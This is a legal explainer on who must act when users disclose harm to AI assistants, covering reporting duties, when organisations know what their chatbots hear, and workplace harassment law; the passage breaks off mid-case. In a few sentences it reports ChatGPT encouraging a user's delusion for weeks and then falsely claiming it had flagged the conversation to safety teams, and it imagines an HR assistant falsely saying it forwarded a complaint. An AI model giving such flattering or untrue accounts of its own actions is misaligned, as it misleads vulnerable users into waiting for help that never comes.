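# When telling an AI assistant something obliges someone to act: duty of care and mandatory reporting

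## What happens after someone confides in an AI assistant, and who might have to act?

People tell AI assistants things they might otherwise tell a friend, a manager, a nurse or the police, such as that a partner hits them, that a machine at work crushed a finger, that they want to die, or that they mean to hurt somebody. A statement that reveals harm, danger or wrongdoing is a disclosure, whether or not the user meant it as a report. Some disclosures oblige a person or an organisation to act. Most of these duties predate AI assistants. Employers have long had to deal with harassment, teachers to report suspected child abuse, and psychotherapists in much of the United States to protect people whom their patients threaten. The law is unsettled for companies that run general-purpose chatbots, and it is now in dispute. Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in British Columbia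 have sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

Take one sentence, "my supervisor keeps touching me", and four places to type it.

An office worker who types it into ChatGPT on a personal account reaches a company that has no connection with her workplace. OpenAI does not know who the supervisor is and has no power over him. If she types the same words into the human-resources (HR) assistant on her firm's intranet, they land in a system that her employer runs, and her employer can move the supervisor, discipline him or dismiss him. Discrimination law can also hold the employer responsible if it knew of harassment and let it go on. (Whether an employer "knows" what only its software has received is a problem of its own.)

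A sixteen-year-old might type the sentence into her school's AI tutor, about the manager at her Saturday job. Because she is a child, the touching may be child abuse, and state law requires some of the school's employees to report suspected abuse. Or a patient might type it into a telehealth clinic's intake bot, where a clinician reads the answers before the appointment. The clinician has to treat her, may have to make a report if she is a minor, and generally may not tell her employer without her permission. Her employer would have had to look into the complaint if she had made it on the employer's own system, but might never hear of it from the clinic.

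### The parties

The user is the person typing. The person at risk may be the user, as with the office worker, or someone who has never used the product, such as an ex-partner, a neighbour's child or a classmate. Many of the hard cases involve someone other than the user, because that person has no contract with anyone involved and doesn't know the conversation took place.

One or two organisations operate an AI assistant. The provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops and runs the AI model. The deployer, such as an employer, school or clinic, offers an assistant to its own users. A provider with its own consumer chatbot is both. A school's AI tutor, however, may run on a model that the school did not build and cannot inspect, so a pupil's words pass through two organisations with different powers and perhaps different duties. ChatGPT lets an adult name a "trusted contact" who is notified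 if the user seems to be in serious danger, but OpenAI does not enable the feature in the workspaces it sells to businesses and educational institutions. An employee who writes about suicide on a work account therefore has no such contact, although she could name one on a personal account.

A licensed professional, such as a doctor, psychologist or social worker, may also have to act. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) write in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, that clinicians take on a duty of care, with enforceable limits on when and how they must act, and that AI systems do not. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to particular people.

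An AI model has no legal duty to act on what someone tells it, because it is not a legal person, and nobody can sue it or take away its licence. Its output is also poor evidence that anyone has acted. In 2025, ChatGPT spent weeks encouraging a user named Brooks in a worthless mathematical discovery. When he wanted to report the episode, ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI's safety teams. It had not, and *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* recounts that OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT has no means of filing such a report. The legal question after a disclosure is therefore which person or organisation had to act.

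### From conversation to referral

A disclosure can pass through five steps: the conversation, a flag, human review, an alert or referral, and later use. Most go no further than the conversation. OpenAI's process is the easiest to follow because the company has described it at some length. An employer's HR assistant may have no reviewers and just keep a log that nobody reads.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes training ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions, reply with sympathy and direct users to help. In the United States, that means 988, the national suicide and crisis line. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that these safeguards can weaken in very long conversations. ChatGPT may point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

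A flag is an automated mark that a conversation may involve danger or a breach of policy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools that produce flags: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files against digital fingerprints of known illegal material. What a company finds depends on what it sets these tools to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one time looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

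Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context. They may dismiss it, ban the user, or send it for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. This step depends on having enough staff, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up.

After reviewing a conversation, the company may alert a parent, teacher, chosen contact or crisis service. It may also make a proactive referral, which means reporting the conversation to the police or another state authority that has not asked for it. OpenAI alerts parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's. It also alerts trusted contacts, without sharing chat details or transcripts, and promises that a trained person reviews each of these notices first. Alerts can fail without anyone noticing. When testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's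 *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, no alert reached the "parents".

Referral to the police is for danger to others. OpenAI's stated test is an "imminent and credible" risk, which does not require the user to have named a target, a means and a time. In August 2025 the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons, and early in 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that did. Crisis lines, by contrast, send police or an ambulance without the person's consent in some cases of imminent risk, a practice many of them call active rescue.

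In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He noted her hobbies and the places she went, and described waiting for her in a gym car park, shooting her if she turned him down, and then killing himself. OpenAI detected and reviewed the conversation and reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns. Reviewers have only the conversation to go on, and what a user writes in it may be false.

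Later use covers whatever happens to the record afterwards, including demands for it from police and courts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025, of which 62 led to disclosure of data, and 146 such requests in the first half of 2026. Investigators may also receive only part of the record. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days over an alleged plan, discussed with ChatGPT, to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over his queries without ChatGPT's replies.

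### Five kinds of obligation

"Having to act" can mean several things, and a person may owe one of them without owing the rest.

The mildest duty is to respond safely, which means giving the user an answer that does not add to the danger and, where possible, leads to help. This duty falls on whoever controls the assistant's behaviour, and it requires no one to learn the user's name. The duty to investigate means finding out whether the reported harm happened and, if it did, stopping it. Only an organisation with some authority over the people concerned can do that properly, so this duty belongs to employers and schools and is poorly suited to a chatbot company.

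A duty to warn or protect requires taking reasonable steps on behalf of someone in danger. Courts first imposed it on psychotherapists whose patients threatened other people. A therapist can meet it by warning the threatened person, and in some states calling the police or arranging hospital care may also be enough. The duty to report to an authority is narrower and more mechanical. Mandated reporters are people whose jobs bring them under a statute that requires them to report suspected abuse. Suspicion is usually enough, so a teacher does not have to establish the facts before calling, and in many places must not wait for the school to establish them. The school may still have to investigate after the teacher reports.

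The final duty is to keep records, such as logging a workplace injury, noting a clinical risk assessment, or preserving material for the police. An assistant creates a dated, word-for-word transcript of every disclosure by default, so a deployer may find that it holds a record of something it was supposed to have acted on.

### Must, may and must not

The law may also require, permit, or forbid each duty-holder to disclose information to an outsider.

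A provider's clearest legal duty to act concerns child sexual abuse material. United States law requires online providers to report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know of it, but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI sends its reports to NCMEC, which reviews them and forwards them to the police.

Referring threats of violence to police has mainly been left to AI companies' discretion. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" an imminent threat to others to law enforcement. By April 2026 it was using firmer wording, "we notify law enforcement". Both statements are company policy, which OpenAI can change. Such a promise might still matter in court, but it is not the same as a statute that specifies whom the company must call and when.

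Duties not to disclose come chiefly from confidentiality and privacy law. A clinic cannot tell a patient's employer what she said just because it thinks the employer should know. Such prohibitions usually have exceptions for emergencies, so a clinician who must keep a patient's confidence can be allowed or required to break it once the patient names a victim. Users of consumer chatbots have less legal protection. Saltz and Leibowicz found that current systems lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and they leave open whether an AI company should break a confidence where a clinician would have to.

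### How many people disclose danger

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) put the first group at about 1.2 million people. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) gave a figure of 900 million weekly users. If the rates have held, roughly 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 630,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

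These numbers are uncertain. OpenAI called them an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. Its detection system has to allow some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and because those cases are so rare, even a small error rate changes the total a good deal. The weekly counts also can't be added together, since the same person may appear in many of them. I would not rely on the second digit of 1.35 million, but the order of magnitude is hard to dispute.

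The October 2025 estimates leave out threats to other people, harassment, abuse and injury at work. For those, the only numbers available are for the last step, referral to law enforcement. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, a figure also reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Rijo points out that OpenAI published no earlier quarter for comparison, no countries, no outcomes and no count of the conversations behind the referrals. Comparing the 200 referrals with a million suicidal users would be a mistake, because the referrals concern possible violence and OpenAI's published test for them is risk to others.

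Reports to NCMEC, which the law requires the company to make, are by far the largest category, with 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Many of these concern illegal files rather than confidences, and several reports can relate to one user.

Many chatbot users are children. Nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots every day, according to a Pew Research Center study cited by NBC Palm Springs, and Saltz and Leibowicz write that up to one in eight US adolescents use them for mental-health support. It is much less clear how often harm follows. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 accounts that users and their relatives had sent to a support group; 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts, five described harm to others and four described a death by suicide. Because all the accounts came from people who had come forward to report harm, they show what can happen but not how often it does.

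### Disclosures and the duties they may set off

The table starts from United States law. Whether each entry applies depends on the state, the product and who learned what.

| What the user discloses | Who may have to act | What they may have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment at work | Employer | Investigate, stop it, keep records |
| Injury or hazard at work | Employer | Record it, correct the hazard, report severe injuries to the regulator |
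| Sexual harassment of a pupil | School | Respond, investigate, keep records |
| Abuse or neglect of a child | Teachers, clinicians and other mandated reporters | Report to child-protection services or the police |
| Child sexual abuse material | Provider | Report to NCMEC, preserve the material |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | Clinician, clinic or school; chatbot operators under some state laws | Respond safely, assess the risk, protect the user |
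| A threat to another person | Psychotherapist; for providers, unsettled | Warn or protect the person threatened |

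## When does an organisation legally know what a user told its AI?

When the office worker types "my supervisor keeps touching me" into her firm's HR assistant, most of her employer's duties to act depend on whether that counts as telling her employer. A company has no mind of its own, so courts and legislatures have developed rules for deciding what it knew and when. They wrote nearly all of those rules for organisations in which people passed on the information.

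### Actual, constructive and imputed knowledge

An organisation has actual knowledge of something when a responsible person in it has learned it. If the head of HR reads the worker's message, the employer knows. Constructive knowledge is what the organisation would have learned with reasonable care, and the law treats it as knowing this. Imputed knowledge is an agent's knowledge that the law attributes to the organisation the agent acts for. In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. Employees are the usual example. The categories overlap because a company can learn things only through people, so even the head of HR's knowledge reaches the company by attribution.

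Constructive knowledge covers two different situations, which DeMott (2003) distinguishes in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* using an imaginary estate agent called Dora. Dora notices small piles of sawdust around a building's foundations and knows that sawdust suggests termites, but she looks no further because she doesn't want to delay the sale. She has "reason to know" about the termites. If she had never visited the building, one could say only that she "should know" about them, and only because she had a duty to inspect. An unread chat log resembles the building she never visited, whereas an automated flag on one conversation is much closer to the sawdust.

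DeMott was the lead drafter of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American common law that courts often follow but don't have to. Under its section 5.03, a fact that an agent "knows or has reason to know" counts against the principal if it is material to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case that shows how far this can go. A manufacturer had printed its purchase terms, including an arbitration clause, on the wrappers of roof shingles. Roofers opened the wrappers, and the court held that the homeowners who had hired them could not plead ignorance of the terms, even though the roofers may not have read them.

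DeMott justifies attributing an agent's knowledge to the person or organisation they act for by arguing that agents have reasons to keep bad news to themselves. An employee may guess that the boss would prefer not to hear it, or the boss may have made that clear. With attribution, an injured outsider does not have to prove any such understanding, which would often be impossible.

The rule covers only facts that matter to the agent's job, so the law may not attribute to an organisation a complaint that reaches a payroll clerk by accident. Confidentiality can also prevent attribution. DeMott cites a North Carolina decision that refused to attribute to an employer what the company physician had learned from employees who were his patients. Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, also describes an exception for knowledge that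 an agent acquires in a course of conduct entirely adverse to the principal. Without it, an embezzler's knowledge of his own theft would be attributed to his employer.

### Can software be the agent?

If the HR assistant were an agent in this sense, the worker would nearly have won her case, because she told it something material to its job. The orthodox view is that it can't be one. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that a program is not a legal person, so the common law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. American statutes on electronic transactions use the phrase "electronic agent", but their definition of "person" excludes such programs. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) adds two reasons. Agency requires consent from both sides, which software cannot give. It also relies on the threat of liability and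 lost pay to control agents, and neither threat can influence a program.

Yet Desai and Riedl also help the worker's case by observing that when a principal requires a human agent to pass on information, the human has "great room to disobey", while software has little. The usual reason for imputing an agent's knowledge to the principal is that a human agent may be tempted to keep quiet, and an HR assistant has no such temptation. If it does not forward a complaint, either somebody set it up that way or nobody thought to set it up otherwise, and both are the employer's doing. This is a good argument for holding the employer responsible for its design choices, although it does not make the assistant an agent.

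Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) would go further and treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable human principals. It points out that courts have never needed direct access to a person's mind to find intent; they infer it, impute it and sometimes invent it for practical purposes. The same could be said of knowledge. But the proposal mainly concerns what AI systems do, and a court would have to extend it to hold that a company knows whatever its software has processed. Petrin (2026) thinks existing corporate liability doctrine is broadly adaptable but difficult to apply wherever attribution depends on a particular person's fault. A requirement that somebody "knew" raises the same difficulty.

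The better argument for the worker accepts that the assistant is a tool. A fax machine is not an agent either, but a company that publishes its fax number for complaints can hardly deny receiving the complaints faxed to it. Two sets of commercial rules that states have enacted in largely uniform versions take a similar approach. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, in the West Virginia Legislature's *§46-1-202. Notice; knowledge*, a recipient receives a notice when it comes to their attention or is duly delivered to a place they have "held out" for such communications. An organisation is also treated as having notice from the time the information would have reached the right individual if the organisation had exercised due diligence, which means maintaining "reasonable routines" for passing on significant information. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, in the Massachusetts General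 Court's *Section 15*, an electronic record is received when it enters a system that the recipient has designated or uses for that type of information, provided that the record is in a form the system can process and the recipient can retrieve it. This applies "even if no individual is aware of its receipt".

A lawyer for the employer would reply that these rules govern commercial dealings, so they apply to a harassment complaint only by analogy, and that receiving information is not the same as knowing it. The Commercial Code defines "knowledge" as actual knowledge and "notice" more broadly. Much therefore depends on the wording of each duty. One test in harassment law is whether "appropriate persons" learned of the complaint, while the reporting period set by OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, starts when someone tells the employer or "any of your agent(s)".

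The phrase "of that type" matters too. An assistant offered to employees for raising concerns about colleagues is a place for receiving complaints, but a bot for checking their remaining holiday probably isn't, even if both run on the same model and sit on the same intranet page.

### What the chatbot cases decided

No court is known to have ruled on whether an organisation knows what a user told its chatbot. The closest rulings concern what a chatbot told a user.

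The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that a traveller could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page on the same website ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

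A German appeal court reached a similar result in 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the cosmetic-treatment company Aesthetify because its website chatbot had described the company's two doctors as specialists, a title they did not hold. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The decision was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper found no comparable American ruling at that time. Under a California statute, AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it may still contest whether the harm was foreseeable.

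These decisions concern statements, and they do not establish that a company knows what its chatbot has been told. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not need to find that anyone at Air Canada knew what the chatbot had said, because carelessness was enough. Still, the reasoning gives the office worker some help. If an assistant is part of the employer's own system when it gives out information, the employer will struggle to argue that it is separate when it receives a complaint. That supports the fax-machine argument but not the idea of software as an agent, since a website isn't an agent either.

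### One complaint, five set-ups

If the worker types her sentence into the HR assistant and tells nobody else, what her employer knows the next day depends on how someone configured the system.

**The chat is not stored.** The assistant replies with sympathy and a link to the harassment policy. Nobody has actual knowledge. Imputed knowledge would require the software to be an agent, which the orthodox view rules out. The electronic-transactions rule is of little help, because it covers systems from which the recipient can retrieve the record. The worker's remaining argument is that the employer had constructive knowledge, because it invited complaints and then discarded them, and so failed to keep a reasonable routine. That argument is respectable if the assistant was presented as a place to complain, but otherwise weak. She would also have to prove what she typed, perhaps with a screenshot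 like the one Moffatt kept.

**The chat is stored but unread.** The employer can retrieve the record. Receipt is arguable if the assistant is a channel for complaints. Constructive knowledge is arguable too, but it depends on a duty to look, as Dora's did. Few people would expect an employer to read every exchange its staff have with a general writing assistant. An employer that labels the product "HR Help" and never opens the log is in a worse position.

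**The chat is flagged but unreviewed.** An automated classifier has flagged the conversation as possible harassment, but no one has reviewed it. If an HR manager has seen the alert and not opened it, there is a good case that she had reason to know about the harassment. What she had reason to know would then be imputed to her employer. If nobody has seen even the alert, the worker has to rely on constructive knowledge. The worker's case is still stronger than with an unread log, because the employer built a system to find such messages and then ignored its output. A flag that is usually right gives more reason to look than one that often marks harmless messages.

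Flags also create dated records. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) lists ticket timestamps and algorithmic escalation logs among the records that can show when an employer had notice and what it did next, but warns of opaque decision rules and incomplete audit trails. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes similar evidence in a wrongful-death complaint against an AI provider, *Gavalas v. Google*, which alleges that Google's systems flagged a user's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. The allegations are unproven, and the number of flags does not show that any employee read one.

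**A vendor's staff review the chat.** A person has now read the complaint, so the vendor that employs her very probably knows about it. It is harder to say whether the worker's employer does. Under section 5.03, the vendor must be the employer's agent, and the complaint must be material to what the vendor was doing for the employer. If the contract requires the vendor to screen conversations for danger and escalate them, both conditions look satisfied, and the law may treat the employer as knowing about the complaint even if the vendor never escalated it. If the reviewer was checking answer quality for the vendor's own purposes, the conditions probably aren't satisfied. Paying a supplier does not in itself make it an agent. DeMott discusses a case in which a commercial sponsor had given a website operator $8,000 but had no right to control what he published, and the court found no agency.

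The vendor case is harder still if a confidentiality clause forbids the vendor to show the employer individual conversations. If the clause is meant to protect employees, the vendor's reviewer resembles the company physician, and her knowledge may not be imputed to the employer. If the employer asked for the clause to avoid hearing about complaints, it resembles the private "don't tell me" understanding that imputation is meant to defeat. The wording could be the same in both cases, so a court would have to work out the clause's purpose.

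**The deployer's own staff review the chat.** If the reader works in HR, the employer has actual knowledge by any ordinary standard, and any dispute will be about how it handled the complaint. It is less clear whether the employer has knowledge when other staff read the chat. A technician who comes across the message while fixing a fault knows about the harassment but may not be responsible for handling complaints. An occupational-health nurse may owe the worker confidentiality. An employer would still be unwise to rely on either point, because company policy may well require the technician to pass the message on.

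### The incentive not to look

The employer's legal position steadily worsens as it moves from deleting chats to reading them. An organisation worried mainly about being sued could therefore decide to collect little, flag nothing and review less. Lior raises the concern that a broad duty to protect people might likewise tempt AI companies to stop monitoring, so that they never acquire the knowledge that triggers the duty.

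The law firm Greenspoon Marder's *Employees Are Asking AI About Their Workplace Rights* warns that employees' early exchanges with AI often contain facts an employer would not want opposing lawyers to see. It recommends that employers confine staff to approved platforms, monitor how they use them, and keep legal questions off those platforms unless the employer's lawyer is directing the work. But an employer that monitors will sooner or later read a message like the office worker's, and will then have to deal with it.

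Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, someone who suspects a fact and chooses not to confirm it may be treated as knowing it. English judges call this "blind-eye knowledge", after Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at Copenhagen to avoid seeing a signal to retreat. DeMott quotes a five-step scale from an English case, *Baden v. Société Générale*. The first three steps are actual knowledge, "wilfully shutting one's eyes to the obvious", and wilfully and recklessly failing to make the inquiries an honest and reasonable person would make. The last two don't require wilfulness and cover people who knew of circumstances that would have revealed the facts to an honest and reasonable person, or would have led such a person to ask questions.

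Wilful blindness requires both a suspicion and a decision not to follow it up. An employer that sees a growing number of harassment flags and switches off the classifier has both. Never storing chats because staff asked for privacy may involve neither.

It is harder to say what a large provider legally knows. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, but that is not a suspicion about any one of them. The shipping cases behind "blind-eye knowledge" concerned owners who suspected that a particular ship was unseaworthy. Lior predicts that courts would reject wilful blindness by AI companies, given clear evidence that serious harm is already occurring. No court has yet tested this prediction. She may be right about the result, but such general evidence better supports a duty to maintain reasonable safeguards than a finding that the company knew about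 a particular user.

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes measuring what a company knows by how cheaply and reliably it could find out. Each available method of checking a fact gets a score:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + time needed ÷ reference time)

The reference time depends on the context. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best method for finding it, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score passes a threshold that depends on the legal standard and the stakes. Suppose the reference time is one eight-hour working day and the threshold is 0.8. An automated search of the HR logs that takes a minute and errs 10% of the time scores about 0.90. Reading the logs by hand for 20 days, with a 5% error rate, scores about 0.05. The company therefore "knows" about the complaint only if it owns the search tool. Perrier suggests that skipping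 such a quick search could also support a finding of wilful blindness.

This is a proposal, not the law. One drawback is that a company could limit what it legally knows by buying a worse search tool, since a better one can only raise its score. Another is the difficulty of deciding what to search for. Checking whether a particular supervisor has harassed anyone takes a minute once somebody thinks to ask, but a company could ask endless questions like that. This objection is much weaker for harassment, abuse and threats, which an organisation can anticipate and search for routinely.

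### What a disclaimer can do

Many organisations will try a simpler fix, an on-screen notice such as "This assistant is not a reporting channel. To report harassment, contact HR." This can help by telling workers where to go and weakening the argument that the employer presented the assistant as a place for complaints. The electronic-transactions rule on receipt applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a clear term that the user has accepted could displace it.

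Agency law also gives weight to what an organisation visibly conveys. DeMott describes a seller that delivered railcars to a man whose email address carried another company's domain name. His cheque bounced, and the court refused to hold the other company to the deal because an email address is too little evidence of what its holder is authorised to do. By the same reasoning, a company logo on a chatbot does not show that the chatbot is authorised to take complaints. But a limit on an agent's authority protects the organisation much less if it is hidden. Thomas Edison's recording company hired singers through an agent and privately told him to promise payment only out of the takings from each recital. He promised ordinary fees instead, and the court held the company to them because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction. An assistant called "HR Help" that asks about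 workplace problems is in much the same position as Edison's agent if its disclaimer is on page nine of the terms of use.

Once an HR officer has read the transcript, the employer knows what the worker told the assistant, whatever disclaimer the worker saw on the screen. Similarly, a manager who sees a flag has reason to know about the problem, and a disclaimer does not change that. A disclaimer also does not bind a colleague whom the same supervisor is harassing and who never used the assistant.

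The assistant may also contradict it. An HR assistant could falsely tell the worker that it has passed her complaint on, as ChatGPT did with Brooks, and she might then wait for a call that never comes. *Moffatt* applies most directly here, because she would have relied on a false statement. Air Canada pointed to the correct rule elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

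## Does telling a workplace assistant about harassment oblige the employer to investigate?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, does not list the steps an employer must take after a complaint. It makes employers liable for some harassment, and liability often depends on what the employer did once it knew. Investigating a complaint therefore protects the employer as well as the worker, because an employer that knew and did nothing will usually have a weak defense in court. Whether the employer's knowledge affects its liability depends on who the harasser is.

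### Co-workers and supervisors

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, says on its *Harassment* page that harassment is unlawful when a worker has to endure it to keep her job, or when it is severe or pervasive enough that a reasonable person would find the workplace intimidating, hostile or abusive. Petty slights do not qualify, and isolated incidents do only if they are extremely serious.

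An employer is liable for harassment by a co-worker if it was negligent, meaning that it knew or should have known about the harassment and did not promptly take suitable steps to stop it. An EEOC regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) extends this to what the employer's "agents or supervisory employees" knew or should have known.

If the harasser is a supervisor, the employer is vicariously liable, meaning it is legally responsible for his conduct whether or not anyone else knew. It has no defence if the harassment included a "tangible employment action", such as dismissing the worker, demoting her or refusing her a promotion. Otherwise it can avoid liability by proving the *Faragher/Ellerth* defence, named after two 1998 Supreme Court decisions.

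The law defines "supervisor" more narrowly than most workers would. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Supreme Court limited the term to people whom the employer has empowered to take tangible employment actions against the victim. A shift leader who hands out tasks usually counts as a co-worker. So the office worker who types "my supervisor keeps touching me" may have only a co-worker case, where she must show that her employer knew or should have known about the harassment.

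### What the EEOC withdrew in January 2026

Until this year employers could look up the details in the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace*, which the agency approved in 2024 and which ran to nearly 200 pages, with more than 70 examples. On 22 January 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to rescind all of it without the usual public comment period, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's EEOC strikes harassment guidance amid debate over transgender protections* (2026). The dispute was mainly over the sections on sexual orientation and gender identity, which a federal court in Texas had already struck down in May 2025. CWC's *EEOC Rescinds Guidance On Workplace Harassment* (2026) reports that Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, also argued that Title VII lets the agency issue only procedural rules, not substantive ones. Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, wanted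 to remove only the disputed sections. Craig Leen, an employment lawyer who served in the first Trump administration, said 95% of the guidance was uncontroversial and hoped the EEOC would reissue that part.

Rescinding the guidance has little legal effect. Paretti points out in *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Harassment* that the guidance never had the force of law, that courts decide what Title VII means, and that state laws against harassment are unaffected. In the EEOC (2026) press release, Lucas stated that the federal statutes and the Supreme Court's decisions "remain firmly in place". The vote also did not change the regulation on co-workers, and the agency's web page still sets out both liability tests, with a notice that the page is under review. The EEOC is still bringing cases, and *Alleged sexual harassment festered for years as HR ignored complaints, EEOC charges* (Romero,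 2026) reported a new one in June. The agency received 88,531 discrimination charges in 2024, and 40% of them included allegations of harassment.

Employers no longer have an official view on details such as how explicit a complaint has to be. This matters for chatbots because people rarely type to them in the language of a formal grievance. The examples below, from the 2024 guidance, show how the agency read the law then, but employers can no longer treat them as its current position.

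### The *Faragher/Ellerth* defence and the chat log

The employer has to prove two things:

- it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly; and
- the worker unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures or to avoid harm in some other way.

The employer must prove both parts of the defence. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employee called Kit never complained about a supervisor's racial harassment, although the employer had a good complaint procedure and had publicised it. The employer is not liable, because Kit didn't use the procedure and the employer stopped the supervisor as soon as a colleague reported him. In another example, Nina waited four months to complain about her supervisor, until she had found a new job. Her employer owes damages for the supervisor's first outburst, which no complaint could have prevented, but not for the later harassment.

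A chat log can help the worker by showing that she tried to avoid the harm. Under the 2024 guidance, steps outside the official procedure, such as a union grievance, could count as reasonable efforts to do so, and a message to the company's own HR assistant seems at least as reasonable. The log is also evidence that the harassment happened. There are often no witnesses, and the EEOC's *Policy Guidance on Current Issues of Sexual Harassment* (1990) treated a complaint made at the time as persuasive evidence that the conduct occurred and was unwelcome. A dated transcript in the worker's own words is among the strongest forms of such evidence.

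But suppose the assistant answered with the names of two people in HR and a link to the complaint form, and the employee closed the window. The employer now has proof that she knew the procedure and did not use it, so she would need a good reason for not complaining. In the EEOC's view, a well-founded fear of retaliation was a good reason, but embarrassment was not. Employers already value proof that employees knew the procedure. Starting on 18 February 2027, a New York law that the governor signed on 20 November 2026 will require employers to obtain employees' acknowledgments that they have received the harassment policy and to keep them for six years, according to Littler's *New York Adds Acknowledgment Requirements for State Sexual Harassment Prevention Policies*.

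The same sentence from the worker can therefore help either side, and a good deal turns on what the assistant wrote back.

### *Fossil v. Harris*

The closest decided case is FindLaw's *Fossil Group, Inc., Petitioner, v. Nicole Harris, Respondent*, a Texas Supreme Court opinion from June 2024. It does not involve AI, but it concerns a complaint supposedly emailed to a reporting system rather than to a person, though nobody could find the email.

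Nicole Harris began work at Fossil's store in Frisco, Texas, in November 2018. Starting in December, an assistant manager, Leland Brown, sent her sexually explicit photos and videos of himself. By her account, he also brushed up against her at work, took pictures of her from behind and followed her to her car. She told two other sales associates but nobody in management. In February she wanted morning shifts to avoid him, but did not tell her managers why. She resigned on 2 May 2019, writing that she was exhausted from juggling three jobs and college. Six days later, an employee who held keys to the store told the store manager that Harris might be one of Brown's victims. The manager called Harris immediately and went to human resources the next day. Fossil fired Brown at the end of the month.

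Harris sued, saying she had reported Brown by email in late April and heard nothing. In her pleadings she described the report as a reply to an in-store survey, but in her deposition she said she had used Fossil's anonymous reporting system. She had no copy of the email, and Fossil produced a report from the system that showed no complaint about the Frisco shop while she worked there. The trial court ruled for Fossil. The court of appeals reversed, holding that her testimony about the email was some evidence that Fossil knew and failed to act.

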